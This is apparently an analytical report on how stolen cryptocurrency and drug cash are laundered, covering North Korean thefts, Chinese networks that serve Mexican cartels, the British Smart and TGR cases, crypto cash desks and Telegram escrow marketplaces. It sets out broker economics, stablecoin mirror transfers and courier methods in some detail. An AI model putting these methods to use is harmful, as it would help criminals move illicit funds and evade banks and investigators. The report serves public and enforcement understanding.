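Much of this became renminbi in ordinary bank accounts. Tian linked an account at China Guangfa Bank to his exchange account, and it received about 491 deposits worth $34.5 million. Li used accounts at nine banks, which received about 2,000 deposits worth $32.8 million. Together, these deposits came to roughly $67 million, about two-thirds of the total. The remaining third may not have left by another route, because the two men also traded about $15.5 million with each other, and the total may count some coins twice.

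Tian also sold about $1.4 million of bitcoin for prepaid Apple iTunes gift cards, in 8,823 transactions averaging $164 each. According to the Treasury, some exchanges accept such cards as payment for more bitcoin. The cards were a small part of the business because, at that average, selling $100 million of coins would have taken more than 600,000 trades.

In their advertisements, Tian told customers that they needed no identification, and Li described a professional business and gave his opening hours. According to the indictment, they converted coins into ordinary money and transferred it to customers for a fee. Prosecutors did not state the fee or say who finally received the renminbi, so the documents show the exchange into ordinary money much more clearly than North Korea's use of the money.

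Investigators from the US tax service, the FBI and Homeland Security followed the coins on the blockchain with help from commercial tracing firms. These firms group addresses that appear to have the same owner, often because someone has spent from several of them in one transaction. Investigators followed the coins to exchange accounts, where they could examine usernames, identity details and linked banks.

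The timing was also suspicious. Tian's exchange accounts had received no deposits for about two months before the theft, and he linked the Guangfa account less than a week after it. He had linked the same bank account to his accounts at both exchanges, and transfers between him and Li connected the two men.

Other evidence led to the hackers. Investigators traced some logins to North Korea, although the hackers had disguised their internet connections. The hackers had also spent $22.43 of the stolen bitcoin on a year of business e-mail for Celas, a fake trading company whose software gave them access to victims' computers. That purchase helped connect the theft to their wider campaign.

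The American authorities had strong evidence against the brokers but less power over the money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Laundering Over $100 Million in Cryptocurrency* announced a civil case against 113 cryptocurrency accounts and addresses, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered their forfeiture in March 2024. The civil case did not name the ten Chinese bank accounts. Prosecutors made the charges public almost a year after the last transactions in the indictment.

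The hackers could use false photographs to exchange one coin for another, but they still turned to Tian and Li for renminbi. The two men sold access to their own bank accounts. Those accounts linked them by name to the stolen coins, and every deposit added to the evidence. A broker who wanted to offer this service without that exposure would need to use someone else's account or cash.

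## Chinese networks and cartel dollars, 2016 to 2026

Tian and Li used bank accounts in their own names. The Chinese networks that launder money for Mexican drug cartels have less need to use their own accounts, because they recruit other people to hold accounts and the cartels supply them with cash. According to the U.S. Treasury, these networks have become the dominant professional launderers for drug traffickers around the world over the past decade. The two largest Mexican cartels, Sinaloa and Jalisco, are more likely than smaller groups to hire professional launderers, and both use cryptocurrency.

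"Chinese" refers here to the launderers' personal and business ties. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials do not appear to use the term to imply a link with China's government.

### How the networks divide the work

FinCEN describes networks whose members work in separate compartments and rely on trust instead of a chain of command. A broker agrees terms with the cartel. Couriers collect the banknotes, and money mules deposit them in bank accounts. Someone else finds a Chinese customer who wants dollars, often through social media or personal contacts, while partners in China and Mexico handle the renminbi and the pesos. American officials used to call these groups "organizations" but now prefer "networks" because of their flat structure.

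Chinese laundering networks are loosely organized, so an arrested courier can probably identify only a few other people. The loose structure also lets a network serve several cartels at once, as well as fraudsters, people traffickers and marijuana growers, which gives it sources of cash in many places. But a broker has no boss to turn to if a partner keeps the money, so personal ties matter a great deal.

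Networks increasingly recruit Chinese students at American universities, whose visas often restrict paid work, to handle the cash. FinCEN believes some of these students think they are just helping other Chinese citizens obtain dollars. Customers may also not know that the dollars they receive come from crime. Customers questioned by banks said they had paid a service to get their savings out of China, but the savings had stayed there.

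The network pays the cartel almost at once, before it has sold the cash, so it needs capital. A network that collects $1 million a day and takes five days to sell the dollars and replace the pesos it has paid out must keep about $5 million in Mexico to go on paying immediately. It needs more if it also promises to cover cash that the police seize. The cartel's work ends when the courier drives away. This may attract cartels as much as the low fee does, since a cartel that smuggles its own cash bears the risk all the way to Mexico.

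Some people both move drugs and launder the proceeds, roles that the networks usually separate. IANS's *Chinese national in US admits conspiracy with transnational drug cartel* (2026) reports that Wenshen Xu, a Chinese national living in Honduras, pleaded guilty. Xu ran a transport network with access to airstrips and armoured vehicles, and his group brought more than 450 kilograms of cocaine into the United States. He and his partners also laundered more than $22 million from cocaine and fentanyl sales through cryptocurrency and trade in goods.

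### When the cartel takes its payment in stablecoins

In the mirror transfer described earlier, a partner in Mexico paid the cartel in pesos, but the network can send stablecoins instead. The U.S. Treasury, drawing on the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment*, says professional launderers will release the coins as soon as they receive the cash. The table compares the two methods.

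| Task | Payment in pesos | Payment in stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the drug cash in the United States | A courier | A courier |
| Pay the cartel | A partner in Mexico who already has pesos | A transfer from the broker's wallet |
| Settle up afterwards | The network has to replace the Mexican partner's pesos | No debt to a Mexican partner, but the broker has to buy more coins |
| Dispose of the cash | Sell it to Chinese customers, usually after mules have deposited it | The same, or use it to buy coins |
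| Spend the money in Mexico | The cartel already has pesos | Someone has to exchange the coins, unless a supplier accepts them |

The main benefit is that the American broker no longer needs a Mexican partner's stock of pesos or a running account with that partner. The broker also doesn't have to trust anyone in Mexico to pay out or to wait for repayment. All the work with banknotes in American cities remains, because street customers still pay for drugs mostly in cash.

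Stablecoins can also replace the payment in China. Law-enforcement officials told the Treasury that networks increasingly sell their dollars for stablecoins, partly because a large transfer between Chinese bank accounts may look like an attempt to evade the currency rules. The network could then pass the same coins to the cartel. But the Chinese customer must first get the coins, usually by paying someone in renminbi, so the bank transfer may just happen earlier.

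Cartels can spend some coins without exchanging them. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Cartels & Crypto* (2025) cites a blockchain study of more than 120 Chinese makers of precursors, the chemicals from which cartels produce drugs such as fentanyl, and 97 per cent of them accepted cryptocurrency. The study traced only about $26 million in payments for 2023, though this was more than seven times the previous year's total. Cartels also have to pay guards, drivers and officials in Mexico, few of whom are likely to want USDT.

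In September 2023 the Treasury sanctioned Mario Alberto Jiménez Castro, whom it called a member of a Sinaloa faction. He arranged for couriers to collect cash in the United States and have the value sent to cryptocurrency wallets. One address received about $740,000 between March 2022 and February 2023. The tracing firm Elliptic found matching transfers in and out, such as 19,200 USDT each way, and concluded that each pair represented one cash collection. A single payment had covered the transaction fees for several of these transfers, which helped to show that they were linked. If 19,200 USDT was a typical amount, the address handled about 39 collections in a year, or one every nine or ten days.

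### Opposite needs

Cartels start with banknotes and buy cryptocurrency because it is easier to send to Mexico, while hackers start with cryptocurrency and want ordinary money. A broker who serves only cartels will therefore accumulate cash and run out of cryptocurrency, and one who serves only hackers will have the reverse problem.

A broker who serves both cartels and holders of stolen cryptocurrency can use each client's money to pay the other. Suppose a courier collects $500,000 from a cartel and the broker sends it 495,000 USDT, keeping 1 per cent. The broker then uses $475,000 of the cash to buy 500,000 USDT from someone who holds stolen coins, and so gains 5,000 USDT and $25,000 in cash. These figures are invented, and the discount on stolen coins varies, but the main advantage at any discount is that the drug cash reaches a new owner without passing through a bank.

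A broker without such a client can buy coins from an exchange, but that usually requires a bank account and an identity document. Mules therefore have to deposit the cash first, and the network faces the same scrutiny as before. As a result, stablecoins reduce the work in Mexico much more reliably than in the United States.

### What the $312 billion measures

FinCEN's August 2025 analysis contains the largest published figure about these networks, about $312 billion in suspicious activity. It covers 137,153 reports that American financial institutions filed between 2020 and 2024. FinCEN does not claim that the networks laundered this sum or that it was all cartel money, though later accounts sometimes imply one or the other.

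Its analysts searched for reports that concerned Chinese passport holders and contained keywords associated with the networks, then removed false matches, partly by hand. Because the sample excluded reports about other nationalities, the large number of Chinese passport holders in it does not show how much laundering Chinese networks do compared with anyone else. The sample also leaves out transactions that no bank found suspicious and networks that used other people's accounts.

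Other features of the data raise the total. A report can include lawful payments, attempted payments that failed, money both entering and leaving an account, and transfers between a customer's own accounts. A bank that files follow-up reports may count earlier transactions again. In one case, institutions filed 34 reports covering $168 million about a Chinese student and the company he had set up, but FinCEN links him to cash deposits of just over $5.5 million.

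A minority of very large reports also account for most of the total. The average report was for $2.3 million, but the median was about $86,000. If every report had been for the median amount, the total would have been less than $12 billion.

The categories below overlap, so their totals cannot be added together.

| Subject of the reports | Number | Suspicious activity |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 137,153 | $312 billion |
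| Cash deposits | 46,360 | over $33 billion |
| People described as Chinese students | 20,282 | $13.8 billion |
| Property purchases | 17,389 | over $53.7 billion |
| Credit cards | 16,799 | $19 billion |
| Possible human trafficking or smuggling | 1,675 | $4.2 billion |
| Laundering through trade, named as such | 512 | $9.7 billion |

Cash deposits appear in about a third of the reports but account for about a tenth of the value. They are the category most closely linked to drug dealing, though banks often did not know where the cash came from. Some of it may have belonged to restaurants or shops avoiding tax.

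Cryptocurrency barely appears in the analysis, but this is weak evidence that the networks used little of it, because banks filed 85 per cent of the reports. A bank can see a customer depositing bags of cash, but not a broker who collects cash in a car park and then sends USDT from a private wallet. The data are much stronger evidence that the networks depended on American bank accounts.

### Sinaloa's partners in Los Angeles

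In June 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against a group of Sinaloa cartel associates and Chinese underground bankers around Los Angeles. The Congressional Research Service counts 24 defendants. The allegations cover October 2019 to October 2023, and the case was still in progress in August 2025.

According to FinCEN's summary of the indictment, the lead defendant, Edgar Joel Martinez-Reyes, travelled to Mexico in January 2021 to meet members of the cartel. They agreed to use money dealers linked to Chinese underground banking. Martinez-Reyes and others then delivered drug cash to the dealers, often hundreds of thousands of dollars at a time. More than $50 million in drug proceeds passed between the two sides.

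The dealers allegedly gave some of the banknotes directly to customers who wanted dollars outside China's currency limits. They spent other cash on property, luxury goods and cars, some of which they shipped to China. They also put money into banks, through cashier's cheques and many small deposits, and moved some through cryptocurrency. Prosecutors have not said publicly how much went by each route, so it is unclear whether the dealers depended on cryptocurrency.

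The indictment also contains rare figures for the fees. Prosecutors put the Chinese dealers' charge at 0.5 to 2 per cent and that of traditional launderers at 5 to 10 per cent or more, in a passage that the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes in *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks*. On $50 million, the cartel would have paid the Chinese dealers $250,000 to $1 million, instead of at least $2.5 million to traditional launderers. These rates are close to the Institute for Financial Integrity's ranges given earlier, but the institute may well have taken its figures from this indictment, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

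In July 2024 the Treasury sanctioned three of the defendants, one in Mexico and two in China. Sanctions can cut people off from American banks and companies, but they don't compel anyone to appear in court.

Other cases involve far more bank accounts than cryptocurrency wallets. Prosecutors in Georgia charged Zhi Dong Zhang, a Chinese citizen, with trafficking and laundering. They say he oversaw a scheme that moved about $20 million through 150 companies and 170 bank accounts, or less than $120,000 an account. In New Jersey, Da Ying Sze admitted coordinating a $653 million laundering conspiracy that included bribes to bank employees. His case contributed to the action against TD Bank, which agreed to pay more than $3 billion in penalties. Opening so many accounts and carrying money to them takes many people, who would still have been needed if the payments to Mexico had been made in stablecoins.

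Launderers can receive long prison sentences. DEA's *Prolific Chinese Money Launderer Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (2026) reports that a federal judge in North Carolina gave a 15-year sentence to a Chinese national who laundered drug money.

### A freelance dealer in a car park

A dealer can exchange cash for coins without an international network. David Scotese advertised online and met customers in the car park of Victory Park in Murrieta, California, according to Bloomberg's *Drug Cartels Are Embracing Crypto and Freelance Money Launderers* (2026). He found customers through LocalMonero, a Monero marketplace that has since closed.

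According to the IRS's *Online cryptocurrency exchanger pleads guilty to operating unlicensed money transmitting business* (2024), Scotese had worked as an exchanger since at least 2016 without registering with FinCEN or obtaining a state licence. When agents arrested him, he had more than $130,000 in cash in his home and car, and hundreds of thousands of dollars in coins and precious metals. In March 2024 he pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit assets worth more than $1.3 million, including cryptocurrency. He faced up to five years in prison.

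His offence was running an unlicensed business. Officials said he asked no questions about where clients' money came from, and the prosecutor warned that such businesses serve drug traffickers. But the announcement of his plea does not say that he worked for a cartel or knew of any cartel money. Bloomberg goes further and treats him as an example of the freelancers cartels use.

Scotese worked more like the early person-to-person traders than like the Los Angeles dealers. One delivery in the Los Angeles case could exceed all the cash agents found in his possession. A cartel could spread its money among many such people, but it would have to find them, check their honesty and arrange every meeting, which a broker does for a fee.

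A New York case suggests that a dealer with better access to the banking system can handle larger sums. Martin Mizrahi accepted drug cash between February and June 2021, converted it into bitcoin and sent it to wallets traffickers chose. The Institute for Financial Integrity reports that a court convicted him in January 2024 of laundering more than $4 million from drugs and fraud, along with $8 million from bank and credit card fraud.

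### The brokers sent from Mexico

Brokers who arrange these collections from Mexico are harder for American police to reach. In January 2026 the Mexican government sent 37 wanted people to the United States, the third transfer since President Trump returned to office. They included four alleged money brokers, whom prosecutors in Kentucky have charged with conspiracy to launder money. *Cartels turn to crypto in game of finance whack-a-mole with DOJ* (Durkin Richer, 2026) describes their business, using court papers and an interview with A. Tysen Duva, head of the Justice Department's criminal division.

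The brokers allegedly had people collect cash in American cities, moved its value to Mexico and kept a percentage. They often used cryptocurrency because the police had made other routes more difficult. Duva said he hoped to learn from the cases exactly how brokers get money out through American banks, which suggests that prosecutors do not fully understand how the schemes work.

In November 2026, El Imparcial's *¿Quiénes son los tres mexicanos culpables de lavado de dinero con criptomonedas* (2026) reported on three Mexican brokers guilty of laundering drug money with cryptocurrency in the United States. They coordinated cash collection, gave instructions for transferring the cash and took commissions. They may be three of the four men in the Kentucky cases.

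The brokers in both reports were in Mexico, and neither report describes them as part of a Chinese network. Cryptocurrency may make it easier for Mexican brokers to compete, because they can pay a cartel without a partner in China. They would still lack the Chinese customers whose fees pay for most of the service, unless they sold the cash to a network that had such customers. If they had to sell the cash at a poor rate, they would probably charge the cartels more. No public figures show whether they charge more.

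### The Cambodian findings

In August 2026 Cambodian and American officials announced that they had found a network in Cambodia laundering cryptocurrency for the Sinaloa cartel. Cheang (2026), in *Cambodia's scam-center underworld linked to Mexico's Sinaloa Cartel and its cryptocurrency millions*, reports that Cambodian police, working with the DEA, raided four places in and around Phnom Penh between 1 and 5 August. They made several arrests and seized over 200 kilograms of drugs and more than a tonne of precursor chemicals.

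The money in the case was about $7 million in cartel-linked cryptocurrency that American officials had seized earlier in New Jersey. The authorities were looking in Cambodia for suspects from that operation. The raids are therefore better evidence of a drug business in Cambodia than of a laundering business. The public evidence for the laundering business consists mainly of official statements.

The connection is plausible because Chinese-led crime groups in Cambodia run scam centres that take in large amounts of cryptocurrency, and a cartel with cash in American cities could use those coins. The United Nations' drugs office reported in July 2026 that Latin American cartels now use Southeast Asia for financial management as well as for drugs and chemicals. But the officials did not say whether the Cambodian network had exchanged scam proceeds for cartel cash, or how it turned the cartel's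 coins into money.

### Have the cartels moved to cryptocurrency?

The evidence for rapid growth is fairly good. HSToday's *Mexican Cartels, Crypto, and the Financial Architecture of the Synthetic Drug Market* cites a TRM Labs estimate that launderers associated with cartels had moved more than $3 billion on blockchains by January 2026, most of it in the previous two years. Kay's *How Industrial-Scale Crypto Laundering Sustains Mexico's Synthetic Drug Trade* (2025) also finds evidence of an industrial-scale operation in American court cases and blockchain data. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, because a tracing firm can count a wallet only after connecting it to a cartel.

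The Institute for Financial Integrity makes the stronger claim that cryptocurrency has overtaken cash, citing DEA figures showing that American authorities seized $2.5 billion in cryptocurrency between 2020 and 2024, compared with $2.2 billion in banknotes. But seizures depend on what investigators can find and take. One court order may capture an entire wallet worth millions, while the same amount in cash could be spread over dozens of cars and flats. The value of seized bitcoin also changes with its price. And some of the coins may have come from online drug dealers, whose customers pay in cryptocurrency rather than cash.

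In its 2026 assessment, by contrast, the U.S. Treasury judges that the volume of laundering through cryptocurrency remains "well below" the volume through ordinary money and other methods. This comparison covers all crimes, not just drug trafficking, and the Treasury gives no totals. It says that for drug traffickers cryptocurrency is one method among many, and that cash smuggling remains popular. Some smugglers take American banknotes into Mexico and bring them back through armoured-car companies as the supposed income of Mexican businesses.

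Congress's audit office, GAO, likewise lists cryptocurrency alongside cash smuggling, trade, Chinese networks and bank accounts that collect deposits from several cities. Duva described cryptocurrency as a "newer trend" alongside cash smuggling.

If all of TRM's $3 billion had moved in the last two years, the rate would have been about $1.5 billion a year, compared with an average of about $6.6 billion a year in suspicious cash deposits in the FinCEN data. Neither figure measures cartel money accurately, because TRM may miss wallets or count the same coins more than once, and FinCEN's total includes cash from other sources. Still, TRM's estimate would have to be several times too low for cryptocurrency to match even the suspicious cash that banks noticed in this one group of customers.

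Trade in goods can move just as much money. One institution told FinCEN about a suspected Chinese network that used thousands of people's credit cards to buy electronics and gift cards. Between 2019 and 2024, the network made over seven million charges worth more than $6 billion, averaging roughly $860 each. The total is twice TRM's figure for all cartel-linked launderers, although nobody has shown how much of the $6 billion was drug money.

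Ordinary financial companies also remain involved. In June 2025 FinCEN accused three Mexican institutions of laundering money for the cartels and processing payments to Chinese chemical suppliers. All three later ceased operations, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The comparison between cash and cryptocurrency can also mislead, because the same money often takes both forms. In November 2024, prosecutors in Florida announced charges against 15 people over an alleged scheme to convert drug cash into cryptocurrency for Mexican and Colombian traffickers. As the U.S. Treasury describes the allegations, couriers picked up cash around the United States and unlicensed dealers exchanged it for cryptocurrency. Other people then changed the cryptocurrency back into cash in Mexico or Colombia and delivered it to cartel leaders. Investigators could count this money as either cryptocurrency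 or cash, depending on whether they traced wallets or watched couriers. More payments of this kind would raise the cryptocurrency total without reducing the use of couriers.

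## Cash couriers who match drug money with hackers' coins, 2021 to 2026

A broker who pays drug dealers in cryptocurrency needs a supply of coins, and hackers have coins they cannot easily sell. American cartel cases rarely show who supplied the coins. British investigators have named two groups of brokers who, they say, took street cash from drug gangs and cryptocurrency from hackers.

### Smart and TGR

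Smart and TGR are Russian-speaking networks that reach more than 30 countries. Britain's National Crime Agency made its investigation public on 4 December 2024 in *Operation Destabilise*, which describes how the networks took in money in one country and made the same value available in another, often by exchanging cryptocurrency for cash. A senior official called the investigation the agency's largest into money laundering in ten years, according to The Independent.

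Ekaterina Zhdanova ran Smart and George Rossi ran TGR. Zhdanova and a colleague, Khadzi-Murat Magomedov, brokered many of the deals. Another colleague, Nikita Krasnov, arranged for courier networks in Britain to collect the cash. TGR members received large amounts of it on Zhdanova's behalf and provided the equivalent in cryptocurrency.

Investigators watched couriers collect cash from gangs in the street, and saw cryptocurrency of the same value move almost immediately afterwards. The gangs used the coins to buy more drugs or firearms, so they did not have to send banknotes to suppliers abroad. The networks also served the Kinahans, a family-run crime group that traffics drugs and guns.

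The brokers' other clients held cryptocurrency. In 2021 Zhdanova laundered more than $2.3 million in suspected ransoms for Ryuk, a ransomware group that locked victims' computers and demanded payment. The agency believes Ryuk extorted at least £27 million from 149 British victims, including hospitals and schools, but does not trace any of that money to a particular British gang. The public evidence that gangs' cash was matched with hackers' coins is that the same brokers served both groups and that the coins moved just after the cash did.

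The U.S. Treasury sanctioned five senior members of the networks and four businesses on the day of the announcement. It had already sanctioned Zhdanova in November 2023. According to a Treasury statement that VOA quoted, TGR also offered prepaid credit cards and hid the source of wealthy Russians' money so that they could buy British property. The sanctions notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists one of the businesses, TGR Corporate Concierge, at an address in central London.

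### What each client ends up with

In an invented example, a gang has £100,000 in banknotes and a hacker has coins worth the same amount. The broker charges the gang 3 per cent, the lowest rate the British agency reports, and the hacker 5 per cent. The hacker's rate is a guess, but the Australian Federal Police say an online ransom-laundering service that police shut down in June 2026 charged between 3 and 10 per cent.

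| | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Gang | £100,000 in banknotes | Coins worth £97,000 |
| Hacker | Coins worth £100,000 | £95,000 in banknotes |
| Broker | Nothing | £5,000 in banknotes and coins worth £3,000 |

The broker keeps £8,000, less the couriers' pay. If both clients are ready at the same time, the broker needs no money of their own. But the clients will rarely have the same amount on the same day, so a broker who pays the gang within minutes probably keeps a stock of coins or has a seller waiting.

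A hacker who lives in Russia has little use for pounds in Britain, so the broker may need a third client. Suppose a Russian businessman wants £95,000 in London. He pays the equivalent in roubles to the broker's partner in Moscow, who gives them to the hacker. The businessman then receives the banknotes in London.

This is a mirror transfer with cryptocurrency added, and Smart and TGR had suitable clients for it. In March 2022, for example, Zhdanova and members of TGR moved more than £2 million into Britain for a Russian client buying property. But the agency has not published a case that shows all three parties in one exchange. The third client still has to spend the banknotes or get them into a bank.

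### Arrests, seizures and fees

In November 2025 the National Crime Agency published new totals for the operation.

| | December 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 84 | 128 |
| Cash and coins seized in Britain | Over £20 million | Over £25 million |
| Seized by foreign partners | No figure | $24 million and over €2.6 million |
| Places | 55 handover locations for one courier network | At least 28 towns and cities for all the launderers |
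| Fee | As little as 3 per cent, but higher in London by summer 2024 | No new figure |

The two counts of places measure different things, since one town can have many handover locations. The courier network with 55 locations covered them in four months, or about one new location every two days. It collected for at least 22 suspected criminal groups across England, Scotland, Wales and the Channel Islands.

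The agency calculated that at 3 per cent the networks would have to launder about £700 million without profit to make up for the first £20 million of seizures. This assumes they bore the whole loss and earned nothing from the clients who supplied the coins. A broker who made 8 per cent in total, as in the example above, would have to launder £250 million.

The agency calls these "billion-dollar" networks but has not published the calculation behind that figure. The British cases it describes in detail total about £35 million, and some may overlap. One pair of London organisers managed couriers who laundered over £12 million in two and a half months, or nearly £5 million a month. Twenty operations of that size would handle more than £1 billion a year, so the description is plausible for networks active in 30 countries, though the court cases alone do not prove it.

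### Two Swedish cases

In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates and Sweden announced simultaneous arrests in a smaller case. The UAE police arrested a Swedish man whom they called the leader of an international gang, and Swedish police detained six other people. The Swedish man had fled Sweden and was the subject of an Interpol Red Notice, a request to police worldwide to find a wanted person. Arab News' *UAE, Sweden bust alleged $7.5m international money laundering network* (2026) reports the arrests, citing the Emirates' state news agency. Swedish police confirmed his arrest in a press release, according to Ålandstidningen's *Ledare för internationell penningtvättsliga gripen* (2026).

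The group allegedly handled about 70 million kronor ($7.5 million) in ten months. TAG 91.1's *UAE-Sweden joint operation targets organised crime network*, which summarises the UAE interior ministry's statement, says the group used cryptocurrency to move criminal money. Investigators traced those transactions, examined other digital evidence and found links to organised crime and contract killings. The statement does not mention couriers or say who supplied the coins, so it is unclear whether the case involved the kind of matching that Smart and TGR offered. The case does suggest that police can still reach a leader who moves abroad if the two governments cooperate.

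A couple in the Stockholm area ran a business that the public account does not link to any international gang. *Man och kvinna får fängelse* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that an appeal court upheld prison sentences of four years for the man and one year and nine months for the woman. The man had handled cryptocurrency worth about 33 million kronor for other people, and police found a large amount of cash when they searched his home in 2025.

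### Shops that exchange coins for banknotes

In some cities, a holder of coins can exchange them for cash at a shop instead of waiting for a courier. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 37 media partners examined these shops in *The Coin Laundry*, published in November 2025. An ICIJ reporter travelled around Ukraine and the UAE with Richard Sanders, an American who volunteers for Ukraine's national police. Sanders makes small exchanges at the shops to learn which wallets they use. The reporter saw more than $130,000 in transactions at over a dozen businesses, whose staff rarely asked for identification.

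The reporter sent 1,200 USDT at a desk in a Kyiv casino and received twelve $100 notes. The clerk asked for a signature and a messaging-app username, which did not have to reveal the customer's identity. The clerk charged no fee. A shop can afford that if it resells the coins at a higher price to people who bring cash.

In the back room of a Kyiv delicatessen, two men used a machine to count out another $1,200 for the reporter. Millions of dollars had moved through the shop's wallets in a few months, and the average transaction was about $15,000.

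Dubai's desks dealt in larger sums. One could exchange up to 200,000 USDT for cash on the spot, and a trader who exchanged $5,000 for Sanders suggested coming back with 30,000 USDT. Sanders also bought a 100-gram gold bar in a jewellery shop for 13,000 USDT, without using cash.

In Canada, a Toronto Star reporter sent 2,000 USDT to a courier service. The service asked for a photograph of a five-dollar note's serial number instead of an identity document, and the reporter had to show the note at the meeting. The note identified the reporter, as a code does in a hawala transfer. Experts told ICIJ's Canadian partners that the transaction probably broke the country's money-laundering laws.

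These tests are good evidence that small amounts were easy to exchange anonymously, but weaker evidence of how a shop would treat someone with millions. At 200,000 USDT a visit, cashing out a theft the size of Bybit's would take 7,500 visits.

Together, the shops handle far more than the tests did. Researchers at the tracing firm Crystal Intelligence told ICIJ that Hong Kong's desks processed at least $2.5 billion in 2024. A later summary from the firm describes one business in Asia that handled roughly $380 million in nine months, about $1.4 million a day. Neither figure separates criminals' money from that of lawful customers, such as migrants sending money home.

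In October 2025 one courier service advertised $10,001 in banknotes in New York for 9,757 USDT, effectively paying customers about 2.5 per cent to take its cash. Pamela Clegg, a blockchain investigator, told ICIJ that this pointed to a criminal group that needed to get rid of banknotes. A business with clean cash could deposit it in a bank, usually for much less than 2.5 per cent. If a broker charged a gang 3 per cent and paid the 2.5 per cent premium to the seller of the coins, only 0.5 per cent would be left for the couriers and everyone else. The gangs that supply the New York cash therefore probably pay more than 3 per cent, or the service makes its money on other transactions.

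The shops also depend on large exchanges. ICIJ found that customers of Binance, Bybit and OKX sent the shops large sums, and that accounts at Binance received more than $400 million from one courier service over two years. An exchange that knows its own customer may not know who is on the other side of a transfer. Binance did not directly answer questions about these transactions, but said it invested heavily in compliance and worked with the police.

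Alona Katz, a prosecutor in Brooklyn, told ICIJ that her team often traces scam victims' savings to what looks like a Ukrainian cash desk but cannot identify the business. Sanders has helped by adding more than 11,200 labelled addresses to a tracing firm's database. In Dubai, however, some shops changed wallets so often that the information went out of date within days.

Crystal credits the ICIJ and Toronto Star investigations with raids on eight London sites and the loss of 47 Canadian licences. Crystal sells tracing services, so it is not a neutral judge. ICIJ has since reported on a Canadian intelligence memo that flagged crypto-to-cash services for knowingly helping to launder money.

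### What limits a courier

Sending £10 million in cryptocurrency is no harder than sending £10. In cash, £10 million would be 500,000 £20 notes, which would weigh half a tonne at about a gram each. A courier would need many trips to carry that, and each trip would give the police another chance to notice.

Matching drug cash with hackers' coins keeps courier trips within one country, so a gang that accepts coins doesn't have to smuggle its cash abroad. In December 2024, Dubai Media Office's *Dubai authorities dismantle two major international money laundering networks* announced charges against 25 people, 21 of them British, over AED461 million ($126 million) in illicit funds. Investigators said smugglers had brought the money from Britain to the UAE.

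Some launderers export goods instead of finding a hacker with coins to sell. Valeriy Popovych and Vitaliy Lutsak used criminal cash to buy vans and lorries in Britain, sold them in Ukraine and converted the profit into cryptocurrency. Buying, moving and selling the vehicles took time, but the two men laundered £6 million this way. In April 2025 a court sentenced them to a combined 13 years.

Surveillance of a courier can reveal several clients at once. An officer who sees a bag change hands knows the place, the time and perhaps the gang, and can look for a cryptocurrency payment of about the same value. Fast payment reassures the gang but makes the match easier to find. A payment made hours later, or in several parts, would be harder to link to the cash, but the gang would have to trust the broker for longer.

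The police can also take whatever the courier is carrying. When officers arrested Giorgi Tabatadze in April 2024, they seized over £750,000 from his car and home. He had helped to launder £2.2 million in total. To recover £750,000 at a 3 per cent commission, the networks would have to launder £25 million, more than eleven times that total.

Thieves pose a similar risk, and a courier who loses drug money to them cannot safely report it. The broker may not know whether the courier was robbed or kept the cash. Splitting the money among more couriers reduces the loss from any one theft, but it also means more people could steal or talk to the police.

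Finally, couriers have to collect the cash in person. The gangs' customers pay in banknotes in Jersey as well as in London. A broker in Moscow or Dubai can send coins to any number of gangs in an afternoon, but needs somebody in or near each town to count the money and take it away.

### Why couriers are easier to replace than coordinators

A courier needs a car, a phone and a willingness to take the risk. The National Crime Agency says many do not understand how big the risk is. According to Sal Melki, its deputy director for economic crime, couriers earning "a few hundred quid" may go to prison for more than five years. He did not say whether that was their pay per trip.

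The agency describes somewhat shorter sentences for couriers: three years each for Tabatadze and a courier in Ireland, and four years and four months for a London courier who laundered over £15 million. Still, a few hundred pounds is very little in return for any of these prison terms. To deter new recruits, the agency has put up posters in English and Russian at motorway service stations.

When the police arrest a courier, the broker loses little knowledge, and somebody else can collect from the same gang the next day because the gang's agreement is with the coordinator. The coordinator knows which gangs have cash, who has coins to sell and which couriers are reliable. The network that served 22 groups depended on somebody all of them would trust with large sums. If the police remove that person, each gang has to find a new contact and decide whether to trust them with its money.

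Coordination in Britain had several layers. Krasnov directed Semen Kuksov, who supplied the cash that Popovych and Lutsak collected. Kuksov and the other London organiser behind the £12 million were sentenced in 2024 to a combined total of more than ten years in prison. The agency says removing such people made it extremely difficult for the networks to operate in Britain.

Prices give this some support. By the summer of 2024, Russian-speaking launderers in London were charging significantly higher commissions because they found it hard to work there. If only couriers had been scarce, a broker could have paid them a few hundred pounds more, which would hardly affect the fee on £100,000. A large increase fits better with a shortage of trusted organisers or a greater risk of losing the cash. But the agency has not published the new rates, and its information comes from its own intelligence.

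The networks kept operating. Police arrested another 45 suspected launderers in less than a year during the operation's second phase. Some may have been under investigation for earlier laundering, but the agency still described the networks as active in November 2025.

The leaders have been harder to reach than the coordinators in Britain. Zhdanova was in pre-trial detention in France in November 2025. The United States sanctioned Rossi on 4 December 2024, and on 25 December a company linked to him bought 75 per cent of Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan. According to the agency, the purchase served to evade sanctions and support payments for Russia's war effort.

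## Telegram marketplaces for laundering services, 2020 to 2026

The British courier networks depended on a few coordinators whom both gangs and hackers trusted. Someone without such a contact can hire a launderer through a guarantee platform, an online marketplace that holds money in escrow for buyers and sellers of illicit services. Most of these platforms consist of Chinese-language chat groups on Telegram. Their main customers are scam operators in Southeast Asia, who need to move victims' money before a bank or exchange freezes it.

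### A deposit instead of a relationship

The largest platform, Huione Guarantee, opened in 2021 as part of the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group. In *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Tom Robinson, co-founder of the tracing firm Elliptic, says thousands of merchants on such marketplaces sell stolen personal data, fake investment websites and laundering services. Customers pay in USDT. Each merchant leaves a deposit with the marketplace, which can use it to compensate customers who don't get what they paid for.

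The marketplace can also hold a buyer's payment until the vendor has finished the work. Fox Business' *Pirro targets illicit Chinese-language marketplace accused of defrauding Americans* quotes Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for the District of Columbia, as saying that Xinbi Guarantee, Huione's main rival, did this when scammers bought services.

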